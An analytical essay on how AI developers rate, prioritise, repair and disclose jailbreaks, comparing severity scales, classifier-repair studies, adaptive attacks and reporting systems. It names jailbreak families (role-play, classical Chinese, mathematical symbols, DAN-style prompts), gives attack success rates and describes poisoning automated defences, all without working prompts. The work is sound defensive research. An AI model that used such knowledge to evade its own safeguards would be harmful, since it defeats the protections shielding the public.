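Either view can be right, depending on who is using the rating. 0DIN tells the affected companies about the techniques it buys. A technique that defeats five companies' safeguards is an important discovery about safeguards, whatever output it produced, and it may well produce something worse on the next model. A developer deciding whether to call in staff overnight needs to know what an attacker can do with the jailbreak by morning.

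The narrow jailbreak is the hardest to rate. Its total CJS score can't exceed the public jailbreak's, because it doesn't score higher on any axis. But if the model has already found a new critical flaw in widely used software, Anthropic's first reason for raising a jailbreak's level applies, and the narrow jailbreak could end up at the same level as the public one. On CNAS's axes, it would be severe for what it unlocks but mild for universality and diffusion, and officials would have to decide its overall severity themselves.

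These ratings would also change at different times. If someone posted the narrow jailbreak online, its CJS discoverability score would jump, but its JEF score would stay at 3.50. If a company later released a free model that could do the same expert work, the narrow and public jailbreaks would both drop to CJS-0, again with no change in JEF. CVSS keeps facts that change over time apart from the base score so that a reader can see which part has changed, whereas CJS combines them in one level.

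### Adding up the scores

CJS and the Forum's scale both add scores that are only ordered labels, one of the practices critics objected to in CVSS. The ranking of two jailbreaks can then depend on the arbitrary spacing between the numbers. Suppose a scale adds four scores from 0 to 3. One jailbreak gets 3 for gain, 0 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 1 for ease of discovery, a total of 5. Another gets 1 for gain, 2 for scope, 2 for deployment and 1 for discovery, a total of 6, so it ranks higher. If the levels of gain were numbered 0, 1, 3 and 5 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the totals would be 7 and 6, and the ranking would reverse even though the jailbreaks and the order of the levels were the same.

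Anthropic could defend adding the axis scores, because it describes CJS as "logarithmic in spirit". Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. If every extra point on any axis doubles the expected harm, a total of 6 means twice the harm of a total of 5, and addition is the correct operation. Multiplying is also reasonable here, since a technique that helps with twice as many tasks and reaches twice as many attackers might do about four times the damage.

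The defence works only if a point is worth the same on every axis. Making a secret technique public might multiply the number of potential users by thousands, while moving up one level of capability gain might double what each of them can do. Anthropic offers no data on this, and it would be hard to collect any because there are so few public records of misuse.

A scale can avoid adding up component scores if experts compare whole cases, as they did for CVSS 4.0. Four components with four values each make only 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and 64 of those have a capability gain of zero. Experts could compare the remaining 192 and put them in order. The ranking would still be opinion, but people can discuss whole jailbreaks more easily than the value of a point.

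### Only cyberattacks

Neither CJS nor the Forum's framework applies to a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, although developers have run bounties for such jailbreaks. A technique like the old DAN prompt, which worked on almost any subject, would get a rating only for the cyberattacks it enabled.

Starting with cyberattacks is defensible because capability gain is easier to measure there. A tester can give the same code to a scanner, a weaker model and the jailbroken model and see which find the flaw. Nobody can safely or legally run the equivalent test for a nerve agent. 0DIN's graders cover chemical and biological weapons, but they check an answer for expected details and don't measure how much it helps someone who already has textbooks and a search engine.

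Of the four, only CNAS's axes cover all these fields and also account for what people could get elsewhere, but they have no scoring rules. For now, a developer who received a jailbreak that worked for both cyberattacks and biology could rate the cyber part on CJS but would have to judge the biological part without a comparable scale. A low CJS level would therefore not be enough to rate the whole jailbreak as low severity.

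### What an agent can reach

Resilient Cyber's main criticism of Anthropic's criteria is that they leave out how a company deploys the model: which systems it can access, what data it can read, and what it can do without approval. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

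The criticism is correct about agents, because the circumstances matter when an outsider manipulates a company's own agent. But CJS mostly concerns jailbreaks of public models. A criminal who jailbreaks one to write an exploit supplies the target himself, so it makes no difference which company's files the model could have reached for another customer.

A jailbreak scale could work like CVSS, with the developer rating each jailbreak and each company that uses the model adjusting the rating. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't make the adjustment, because most never did for CVSS. Companies might be more likely to use a decision tree, since they would have to answer one question about what their agent can do instead of recalculating a score. AIVSS, which focuses on agents and is linked to SSVC, is closer to this approach than any of the jailbreak scales.

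### Who should do the scoring

A developer has an interest in low ratings for jailbreaks of its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest the severity of what outsiders report, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Even FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, has these problems, despite its work for many of these developers.

Software makers often score their own flaws under CVSS, but FIRST owns the rules, and a public database can publish a different score for the same flaw. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the rules for CJS and would also apply them to Claude. The Forum is separate from any single company, but not from the industry. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it depends on industry support.

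Developers have to play some part in rating jailbreaks. To give the Forum's top score for capability gain, a rater has to know what the model can do without safeguards, and for a hosted model only the developer can test this or let someone else do so.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessment, and their tests on models from across the industry would also help to establish a baseline. But the government would then both rate a jailbreak and decide whether to restrict the model, and it might be tempted to choose a rating that justified its decision. Publishing the score on each axis would make it harder to adjust the rating in this way.

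Resilient Cyber prefers OWASP for this work, whose AIVSS project includes people from standards agencies, banks and security organisations as well as from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, so he isn't neutral, but his worry about fragmentation is reasonable. If every developer and regulator has a separate scale, a company that uses three models will have to translate between scales.

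Testing firms are another option, though they depend on developers too. Gray Swan (2026) does private evaluations for AI companies, but it funds its public ones itself, keeps editorial control over them and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. Its tracker and FAR.AI's leaderboard rate models, not individual jailbreaks, so rating jailbreaks would be new work for either organisation.

All of these candidates have conflicts of interest, so whether other people can check a rating matters more than who produces it first. A developer could publish the score on each axis, the tools it used for comparison and the date, without revealing the technique. A second party with access to the jailbreak could then score it independently, and the two could compare scores on each axis.

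The Forum's members could try this under the agreement they signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of these. A competitor may be as inclined to overrate a jailbreak of Claude as Anthropic is to underrate it, but if both gave it similar scores, outsiders would have some reason to believe them. The arrangement wouldn't cover every major developer. The Forum's list of members doesn't include the maker of Grok 4.5, which had the weakest safeguards of the four models in FAR.AI's test.

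## Why a jailbreak is not fixed like a software flaw

A developer has to fix a jailbreak whatever its severity rating, and fixing one differs from patching software. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its post on Fable 5 that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to discover and patch than jailbreaks.

### Two kinds of repair

To patch the online shop from the earlier example, a programmer finds the faulty code, corrects and tests it, and releases a new version. After that, typing in a stranger's order number fails every time. Patches can be incomplete, and the maintainers of Log4j had to release more fixes after their first one for Log4Shell. But a programmer can usually point to the faulty code and specify what it should do instead.

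A model has no such faulty line. A developer typically repairs a jailbreak in four steps:

1. It collects prompts that use the technique.
2. It generates many similar prompts, along with harmless requests that resemble them.
3. It retrains a classifier, or the model itself, to block the first group and allow the second.
4. It tests the result on prompts it kept out of the training, and puts the new version into service if the results are good enough.

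This lowers the technique's success rate. The developer can measure the new rate on the prompts it has, but it can't list every way someone might reword them.

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in this way. The company says it blocks over 99% of attempts, but that figure covers only "the specific technique" in Amazon's report, not reworded versions. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic says the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

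When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison tests, so the repair did little to stop anyone from getting the results in Amazon's report. It did make things worse for programmers whose ordinary debugging requests now went to the weaker model.

### The safety margin

Every classifier misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones (false positives). Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and the developer blocks everything above a chosen threshold. The table shows invented results for 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

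| Block everything above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 8,000 |

Lowering the threshold creates a safety margin, but each further step blocks more harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 350 more harmless ones, or about 18 for each harmful request stopped. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks 3,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. A developer who considers missing a harmful request a thousand times as bad as blocking a harmless one should stop at 0.5.

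The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. If a disguise lowers the score of a harmful request from 0.95 to 0.65, the request gets past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.5. Anthropic can adjust the margin, so it could also respond to a new jailbreak by lowering the threshold for everyone until the retrained classifier is ready.

The size of the margin should depend on the harm at stake. Anthropic accepted many false positives in biology when it launched Fable 5 because misuse there could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" got a user switched to a weaker model, although it later got a normal answer.

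A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. The classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for the production version of January 2026, which was also harder to jailbreak. They measured the newer rate by running the classifier alongside the live service.

That improvement took about a year of research. A developer responding to a new jailbreak within days may have to accept more false positives at first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats, though the comment was about different safeguards, which limit help with building advanced language models.

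### Repairing from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer can block a new kind of attack after seeing only a few examples. The researchers used six published attack strategies against three models. For each strategy, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of the successful prompts, aimed at other harmful requests, and used these as training material. They then tested the repaired systems on new prompts using the same strategies, and on variants they had held back to imitate attackers who adapt.

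The best of five methods retrained a classifier that checks requests. After training on one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and that of the variants by 93.6%. The variants kept 6.4% of their earlier success rate, 16 times the share that the originals kept. A method that filtered prompts by fixed patterns of text also did well on the originals, but its performance dropped much more on the variants.

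The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on all 1,000. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test probably understates the increase because the researchers drew its requests from the same collection as their harmless training examples.

Peng and colleagues also pointed out that this approach works best when an attacker must use a jailbroken model for a long time to do serious harm. If one answer is enough, the repair comes too late to prevent the harm.

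#### Noticing new attacks

Someone has to notice a jailbreak before it can be fixed. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a classifier can miss until then. LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When the same prompts were disguised in three ways that its training had not covered, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

Their own classifier, AdaptiveGuard, flags requests that look unlike its training data and retrains on them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, though one attack took 38. Afterwards it still had an F1 score of 85% on ordinary prompts. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one figure, and 100% would mean no mistakes of either kind.)

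A detector of this kind can miss harmful requests that are worded in an ordinary way. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation that read like normal text, and it never triggered an update. Their paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describes a different system that has updated a commercial classifier at the Chinese security company Sangfor since April 2026. This system also monitors live traffic, but employees confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and retrains the classifier mainly on the samples it gets wrong.

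A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's older manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor's staff took over.

The next table gives the classifier's F1 scores for the three jailbreak techniques that Ming and colleagues studied in detail. They tested the classifier on Sangfor's own traffic and on a published attack of the same type that they had left out of training.

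| Technique | Sangfor's traffic, before and after | Published attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 → 96.2 | 74.8 → 94.0 |
| Role-play | 84.1 → 97.9 | 82.2 → 97.1 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 → 97.0 | 71.5 → 92.4 |

The repairs also worked on the published attacks, though final scores were about 1 to 5 points lower than on Sangfor's traffic. One repair also greatly reduced false positives. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 98% of harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones. A repair therefore doesn't have to increase false positives, as happened with Fable 5, especially if the old classifier was flagging a whole style of writing.

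A later repair can weaken an earlier one. The score on the published classical Chinese attack fell from 97.3 after the third update to 93.1 after the fifth. Software patches can also break something else, but programmers can often trace the fault to a particular change in the code. Sangfor's system allows small drops but rejects a new version if any older threat's score drops by more than five points.

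#### Attackers who adapt

Ming and colleagues tested their own company's product. They used only single requests and exchanges, with attacks that didn't change in response to the repair. Real attackers can keep trying new versions. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 12% of the time, while an automated attacker that learned from its results succeeded 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the model itself, the adaptive attacker trained afresh against the new version and succeeded 1% of the time.

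That is encouraging evidence that a repair can hold against an attacker who adapts, but it covers only one kind of automated attacker. The confidence interval also extends to 6%, and a rate that high would still be enough for someone who can try repeatedly.

Full automation can also make a defence easier to poison, because an attacker could plant misleading examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that can update its stored examples every week or month from public jailbreak collections, without human involvement. Ming and colleagues kept a human check in their system to make it harder to poison.

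### Hosted models and downloaded ones

The developer of a hosted model has one big advantage over a software maker, because a repair protects every user as soon as it goes live. Users don't have to install anything, which avoids the kind of patching delay that left machines open to WannaCry. For example, Anthropic can change Fable 5's classifier on its own servers, and users can't keep the old one.

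A hosted repair also reveals less than a software patch does. Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its patch, then use the exploit on machines that don't have the patch yet. They can't inspect the new classifier's code on Anthropic's servers, and there are no unrepaired copies of Fable 5 to attack. They can still probe the new version with prompts, and they keep the answers they obtained before the repair.

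The developer loses this advantage when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a separate classifier or retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. GPT-OSS-20B's weights are public, so the retraining that cut attacks to 1% helps only if the people running the model adopt the new version.

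Software owners often neglect patches too, but most of them would be victims of an attack, so they have a reason to install the patch eventually. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has a reason to keep the version that complies, and may not even need a jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before release whether the model would be acceptably safe without its safeguards, because the people it is most worried about won't install later fixes.

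### What the impossibility argument proves

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any set of guardrails. Resilient Cyber cited this proof, but the mathematics establishes a narrower claim.

Vassilev models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. His main theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. The argument goes as follows:

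1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. Then a search program could go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an x, and output it.
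4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and only about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is 1,000,000 and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It is much shorter than n and yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

The checker can therefore never verify such a statement when n is large, although infinitely many of them are true. This argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

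But the statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to judge whether the prompt is harmful. The search program even has to be able to go through the forbidden prompts, which Vassilev defines as those the policy blocks. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to his conclusion, because the theorem applies to it but no jailbreak gets through. The proof therefore doesn't establish Vassilev and Resilient Cyber's claim that a successful prompt always exists.

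A second theorem applies the same kind of statement to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of its two cases, the statement is false for every forbidden prompt, and the theorem holds only because the checker can't verify a false statement. If there are finitely many prompts, a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. Vassilev correctly notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt, but that limit is practical, not logical.

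His proofs also leave out false positives. Two papers from November 2026 include them, so they are closer to the choice developers face. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* considers guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. It shows that, for any non-trivial kind of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* reaches a related result for a model's outputs. If no algorithm can settle in every case whether a policy allows an output, then a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

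These results mean that, for policies of that kind, misses and false positives can't both be zero. They don't show how low both can get in practice, which is what a developer needs to know.

Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for building a prompt, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails. This advice is sensible, but his theorem doesn't support it. The experiments by Peng, Ming and their colleagues are better evidence for it.

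### Reporting a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and keeps quiet for a limited time, often a few months, while the maker writes a patch. The researcher can then publish, so the maker can't suppress the report indefinitely. CERT/CC has coordinated such reports since 1988, including those that affect several companies, and the flaws get CVE identifiers.

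Jailbreak reports have no comparable system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The two also tried the reporting tools built into Google's products and found that users could flag a bad answer but could not describe the method behind it.

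Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The rapid-response research supports them on known techniques, though Google is probably right that general robustness will take much longer. That is no reason to refuse reports that could help with a quick partial fix. Google evidently sees the value of outside reports on software flaws, since Shayne Longpre said in his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that it had paid $12 million in a single year to researchers who reported them.

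*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, broad disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, since many flaws transfer between companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to pass on reports of jailbreaks. It would notify all the affected developers at once, set a limited period of secrecy, and publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix problems.

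FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several US universities released in July 2026, already does part of this by sending reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. It still depends on developers choosing to respond.

Even a good clearinghouse would have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed. A software maker can announce that version 2.1 contains the patch, but an AI developer that has cut one technique's success rate to 1% may still be exposed to variants. The clearinghouse would therefore need an agreed test, such as a maximum success rate on variants the developer has not seen. It would also need a fixed deadline for disclosure, or a developer could cite an unfinished repair to keep the jailbreak secret permanently.

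### Publishing when the fix is partial

Publishing a software flaw has a clear benefit because it warns owners to install the patch. That benefit mostly disappears for a hosted model, whose users have nothing to install. Publishing a jailbreak's full prompt also gives attackers a starting point for variants. In Peng and colleagues' test, variants survived the repair much better than the original attacks did.

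There are still good reasons to publish something. Other developers may have the same weakness, customers can choose a different model or limit what their agents may do, and outsiders can press a slow company to act. Research on defences also depends on published attacks, including the six that Peng and colleagues used. Matt Blaze's work on master-keyed locks is a useful precedent, because the owners couldn't simply patch their locks, but once they knew about the weakness they could stop relying on them for valuable rooms.

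Most of these benefits don't require the exact prompt to be public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a deadline, but keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly describes its attacks without the operational details that would help someone reproduce or adapt them. Developers and trusted testers need those details, and Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows researchers to share them with other affected companies.

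The weakness of partial publication is that the public can't check whether the repair works. An independent tester with access to the prompt and fresh variants could test the repair and publish their success rates. If the prompt is already circulating widely, keeping it out of a report protects very little.

### Severity and ease of repair

A developer with several open jailbreaks should therefore estimate how severe each one is, how long it will take to repair, and how much of the problem will remain afterwards. Suppose a team has to deal with two jailbreaks and can put a number on the harm each does per day. The figures in this example are invented.

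| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day before repair | 10 | 12 |
| Days needed for the repair | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the harm that remains | 1% | 40% |

B is more severe, but the team should repair A first. Repairing A prevents 9.9 units of harm a day, so delaying it by ten days allows 99 more units of harm. Repairing B prevents 7.2 units a day, and repairing A first delays it by only one day, which allows 7.2 more units.

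B is still just as serious. Even after its repair, it causes 4.8 units of harm a day, almost half as much as A did before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's CJS scale accounts for this by letting raters raise a jailbreak's level if no fix is likely soon. A higher level is useful for deciding how many people to assign and whether to warn the government, but it shouldn't automatically mean that the slowest repair comes first.

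For B, the developer also needs measures that don't depend on recognising the prompt. It could restrict the affected capability to users whose identity it has checked, or look for signs of misuse across an account's whole history. It can start both while the team is still repairing A.

The estimates in the table are hard to make in advance, but a quick trial would improve them. The developer could retrain a small classifier on the reported examples, then test it on variants, harmless requests and older jailbreaks. If the variants still get through, or the classifier starts blocking many ordinary users, the jailbreak probably belongs with B.

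## Where ranking by reusability goes wrong

Prioritizing the most reusable jailbreaks makes sense if developers can tell one jailbreak from another, reuse saves attackers effort, serious harm takes many answers, and nobody stops an attacker who keeps going. Each of these conditions can be disputed.

### Telling one jailbreak from another

A CVE identifier names one flaw in one product or component. If two researchers report Log4Shell, the maintainers can check whether they mean the same lines of code. A jailbreak is a family of wordings, and there is no agreed way to decide whether two wordings belong to the same family.

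The number of jailbreaks depends on what counts as a separate one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, made up of the 63 random attacks and 385 expert attacks that worked. But Timm and colleagues built every attack around one of 23 core strategies and then added optional extras, which allow more than 100 million combinations. Counting core strategies instead would give at most 23 jailbreaks, which is also accurate but smaller by a factor of nearly 20.

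The boundary also affects severity scores. Suppose a researcher finds five wordings of one role-play disguise. Each works on a different one of five test subjects, and all five work on the same two of ten models, both from one of five vendors, with an average quality of 80%. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets retargetability, the breadth term in the JEF formula, to zero for a technique that nobody can adapt to another subject.

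| How the rater groups the wordings | Retargetability | JEF score |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate jailbreaks | 0 for each | 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.24) = 3.2 each |
| One jailbreak | 5/5 = 1 | 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.24) = 6.2 |

The score nearly doubles although the prompts are the same. On the Frontier Model Forum's scale, a similar set of wordings for cyberattacks could move from the lowest scope score to the highest. According to Tom's Hardware, the highest score requires a jailbreak to work across unrelated kinds of attack without a specific redesign, so the rater must decide whether a new wording is a redesign. That gives developers who want low ratings a reason to split families, and researchers who want credit for a serious finding a reason to merge them.

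#### Attempts at a classification

The benchmarking consortium MLCommons has tried to settle such questions with fixed rules. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier classifications for sorting attacks by the harm they cause or the part of the system they affect, which lets one prompt fit in several places. Their classification sorts attacks by how they work. It has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and each prompt belongs to exactly one mechanism. Researchers can add new mechanisms without reclassifying old prompts.

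The classification is useful for deciding what to test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* used it to choose twelve attacks, at least one from each category. But Maple and colleagues leave out prompts that combine several techniques if none is clearly dominant. That could be a large gap, because Timm and colleagues write that attackers usually combine techniques. Seventeen mechanisms are also too few to identify individual jailbreaks, since two prompts that work in broadly the same way may need different repairs.

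Research papers don't use consistent names either. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers on language model security and merged them into 2,521 groups. GCG, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, appeared under 29 names. Software did much of the sorting, but the researchers had to assemble more than 50 clusters of names by hand.

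Two people who classified the same 115 attacks into a grid of 24 broad cells agreed 86% of the time. Their agreement on the finer categories was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for research, but in triage a disagreement could decide whether a report gets attention tonight or next month. Some categories were also very loose, and one for altered images covered 126 different attacks.

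Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues drew up another classification in *Guarding the Guardrails*, after a contest in which people attacked models. These projects classify techniques, but none assigns an ID number to each newly reported jailbreak the way the CVE catalogue does for software flaws. The list by Iyer and colleagues comes closest, but it covers attacks described in papers, not those reported to developers.

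#### Grouping by repair

A developer can still triage jailbreaks without a perfect definition. In its own queue, it can treat two wordings as the same jailbreak if one fix stops both. By this rule, most variants in Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiment would belong to the same family as the original attack.

The rule works less well between companies, because one company's classifier may catch variants that another's doesn't. For a shared rating, it would be better to publish two scores, one for the exact prompt and one for the widest family of variants that testers can confirm. In the example, these would be 3.2 and 6.2. If one jailbreak ranks above another on both scores, it doesn't matter where the boundary of the family is drawn. CNAS wants the US government to reproduce each reported attack "and its variants", which would provide the evidence for the second score.

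### Software that writes a new jailbreak for every request

The economic argument for ranking universal jailbreaks first depends on how long it takes to make narrow ones. In the earlier example, a universal jailbreak took 60 hours to find and 0.1 hours per answer to use, while narrow jailbreaks took 5 hours per answer. The universal jailbreak saved time overall if the attacker wanted at least 13 answers.

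Suppose software now produces a fresh narrow jailbreak for each request, and the attacker spends only half an hour on it. Then w is 0.5, and the universal jailbreak is cheaper only when

n > 60/(0.5 − 0.1) = 150

| Answers needed | Hours with a universal jailbreak | Hours with narrow ones made by hand | Hours with narrow ones made by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 61.3 | 65 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 70 | 500 | 50 |
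| 150 | 75 | 750 | 75 |
| 500 | 110 | 2,500 | 250 |

An attacker who needs only a few dozen answers would have no reason to look for a universal jailbreak. If w fell to 0.1 hours, a universal jailbreak would never save him time, however many answers he needed. A developer who still ranked universal jailbreaks first would then be defending against a method most attackers had given up.

Research from 2025 and 2026 found that software can produce working jailbreaks with little human effort. However, Timm and colleagues write that methods which adapt to a live model are affordable for a handful of prompts but were too expensive for their own large test. So w has probably fallen, but by different amounts for different models and attackers.

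The calculation also assumes that automation speeds up only the search for narrow jailbreaks. If the same software cut the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from 60 hours to 6, the break-even point would be 6/0.4, or 15 answers, close to its value before automation. FAR.AI's random search was also automated and found universal jailbreaks of two models cheaply. It found none for the two best-defended models, where narrow jailbreaks made by software would be most likely to replace universal ones.

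#### Ranking the software

Writing the software also takes time. If it takes T hours, the total for n answers is T + wn, which has the same form as the effort for a universal jailbreak, U + un. In terms of effort, the software is a universal jailbreak, because it only has to be written once and each answer then takes little work, even though no two of its prompts are alike.

If T is 40 hours, an invented figure, the attacker who wrote the software would do less work with a universal prompt from about 50 answers on. The threshold of 150 applies to an attacker who gets the software without having to write it.

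A developer should therefore rank the software by the same properties as any other jailbreak: the share of requests it succeeds on, the models it works against, the cost of each answer, the skill needed to use it and how easily people can get it. The ranking still centres on reusability, but of the tool instead of the prompt.

A developer may see only the prompts, not the program that wrote them. Suppose one program produces fifty prompts that each unblock a single request, and they arrive as separate reports over a month. Each report would get a low score for breadth, so all fifty could end up at the bottom of the queue. Blocking those prompts would achieve little, because the program would write fifty more.

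Iyer and colleagues avoid this confusion by listing methods for generating attacks separately from the attacks those methods produce. The methods account for about 40% of the mentions they sorted, so they are common in the research. A form for reporting jailbreaks could make the same distinction by asking how the researcher produced the prompt. If a program generated it, the developer can run that program against a repaired model and measure how much its success rate has dropped. The retraining experiment on GPT-OSS-20B did something similar.

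### When one answer is enough

Reusability matters less if a single answer can do serious harm. A developer can block a prompt for everyone within a day, but it can't take back an answer the model has already given. A narrow jailbreak that produces one seriously harmful answer could therefore be worse than a universal one that unblocks hundreds of trivial requests.

MLCommons faced a similar problem when deciding which benchmark results to publish. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the team treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. For each hazard, the team considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers lacked information or materials. It was especially cautious about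 indiscriminate weapons because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is part of what stops people from causing them.

The benchmark's results give some reason for that caution. Across eight models with public weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for disguised ones, and the increases were largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. These figures are rough because the benchmark had only 24 basic requests for each hazard and its automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Even an answer that is unsafe by the benchmark's standard may not be enough to build anything.

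#### How often that happens

In biology, a beginner probably needs more than one answer, which is why Davies's team and Anthropic's testers concentrated on jailbreaks that work across a series of questions. That choice reflects what safety teams believe a beginner would need, and there is no public count of real cases to check the belief against.

The number of answers a person needs also depends on what they already know. A trained biologist, for example, may be stuck on only one step. Suppose 100 people want to complete a process that takes ten answers, and two of them are missing only one answer, the same one for both. A narrow jailbreak that provides this answer helps those two, while a universal jailbreak helps all 100. The universal jailbreak should still rank first if it covers the same step, but the narrow one is still dangerous, and the two people it helps are the most capable of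 the 100.

A cyberattack also tends to take many steps. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, so the longer tasks took more work. But a jailbreak that works only once can still produce a class break if the answer contains a new flaw in widely used software, because the attacker can then use that flaw against every machine that runs the software.

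That harm is at least partly reversible, because the software's maker can patch the flaw if somebody reports it, although Verizon's figures showed that patching is slow. There is no equivalent fix for dangerous knowledge of biology.

#### Raising a narrow finding

Under Anthropic's CJS scale, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but a rater can raise the final level if one output is serious enough. This correction is sensible, but it depends on the rater's discretion. Anthropic's example is also an output that the jailbreak has already produced, so an attacker may have it before the rater raises the level.

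A developer could consider earlier what the worst single answer from a jailbreak might be, using criteria like those of MLCommons, and use it to set a minimum rank. Breadth would then rank jailbreaks whose worst answers are about equally dangerous. A prompt that unblocks five hundred mild requests would no longer outrank one that unblocks a single catastrophic request.

Ranking a jailbreak highly doesn't help with answers people have already obtained by using it. When a software flaw is dangerous enough, CISA's 2026 directive requires agencies to look for intruders as well as install the patch. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be to search past conversations for earlier uses and, if an answer described a software flaw, to warn the software's maker.

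### When reuse gives the attacker away

A software maker can't see an attacker run an exploit on a victim's machine. Microsoft had no record of each use of EternalBlue and had to rely on victims and researchers to learn about attacks. But every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can log it and ban the account. Each time an attacker reuses a jailbreak, the developer gets another chance to notice.

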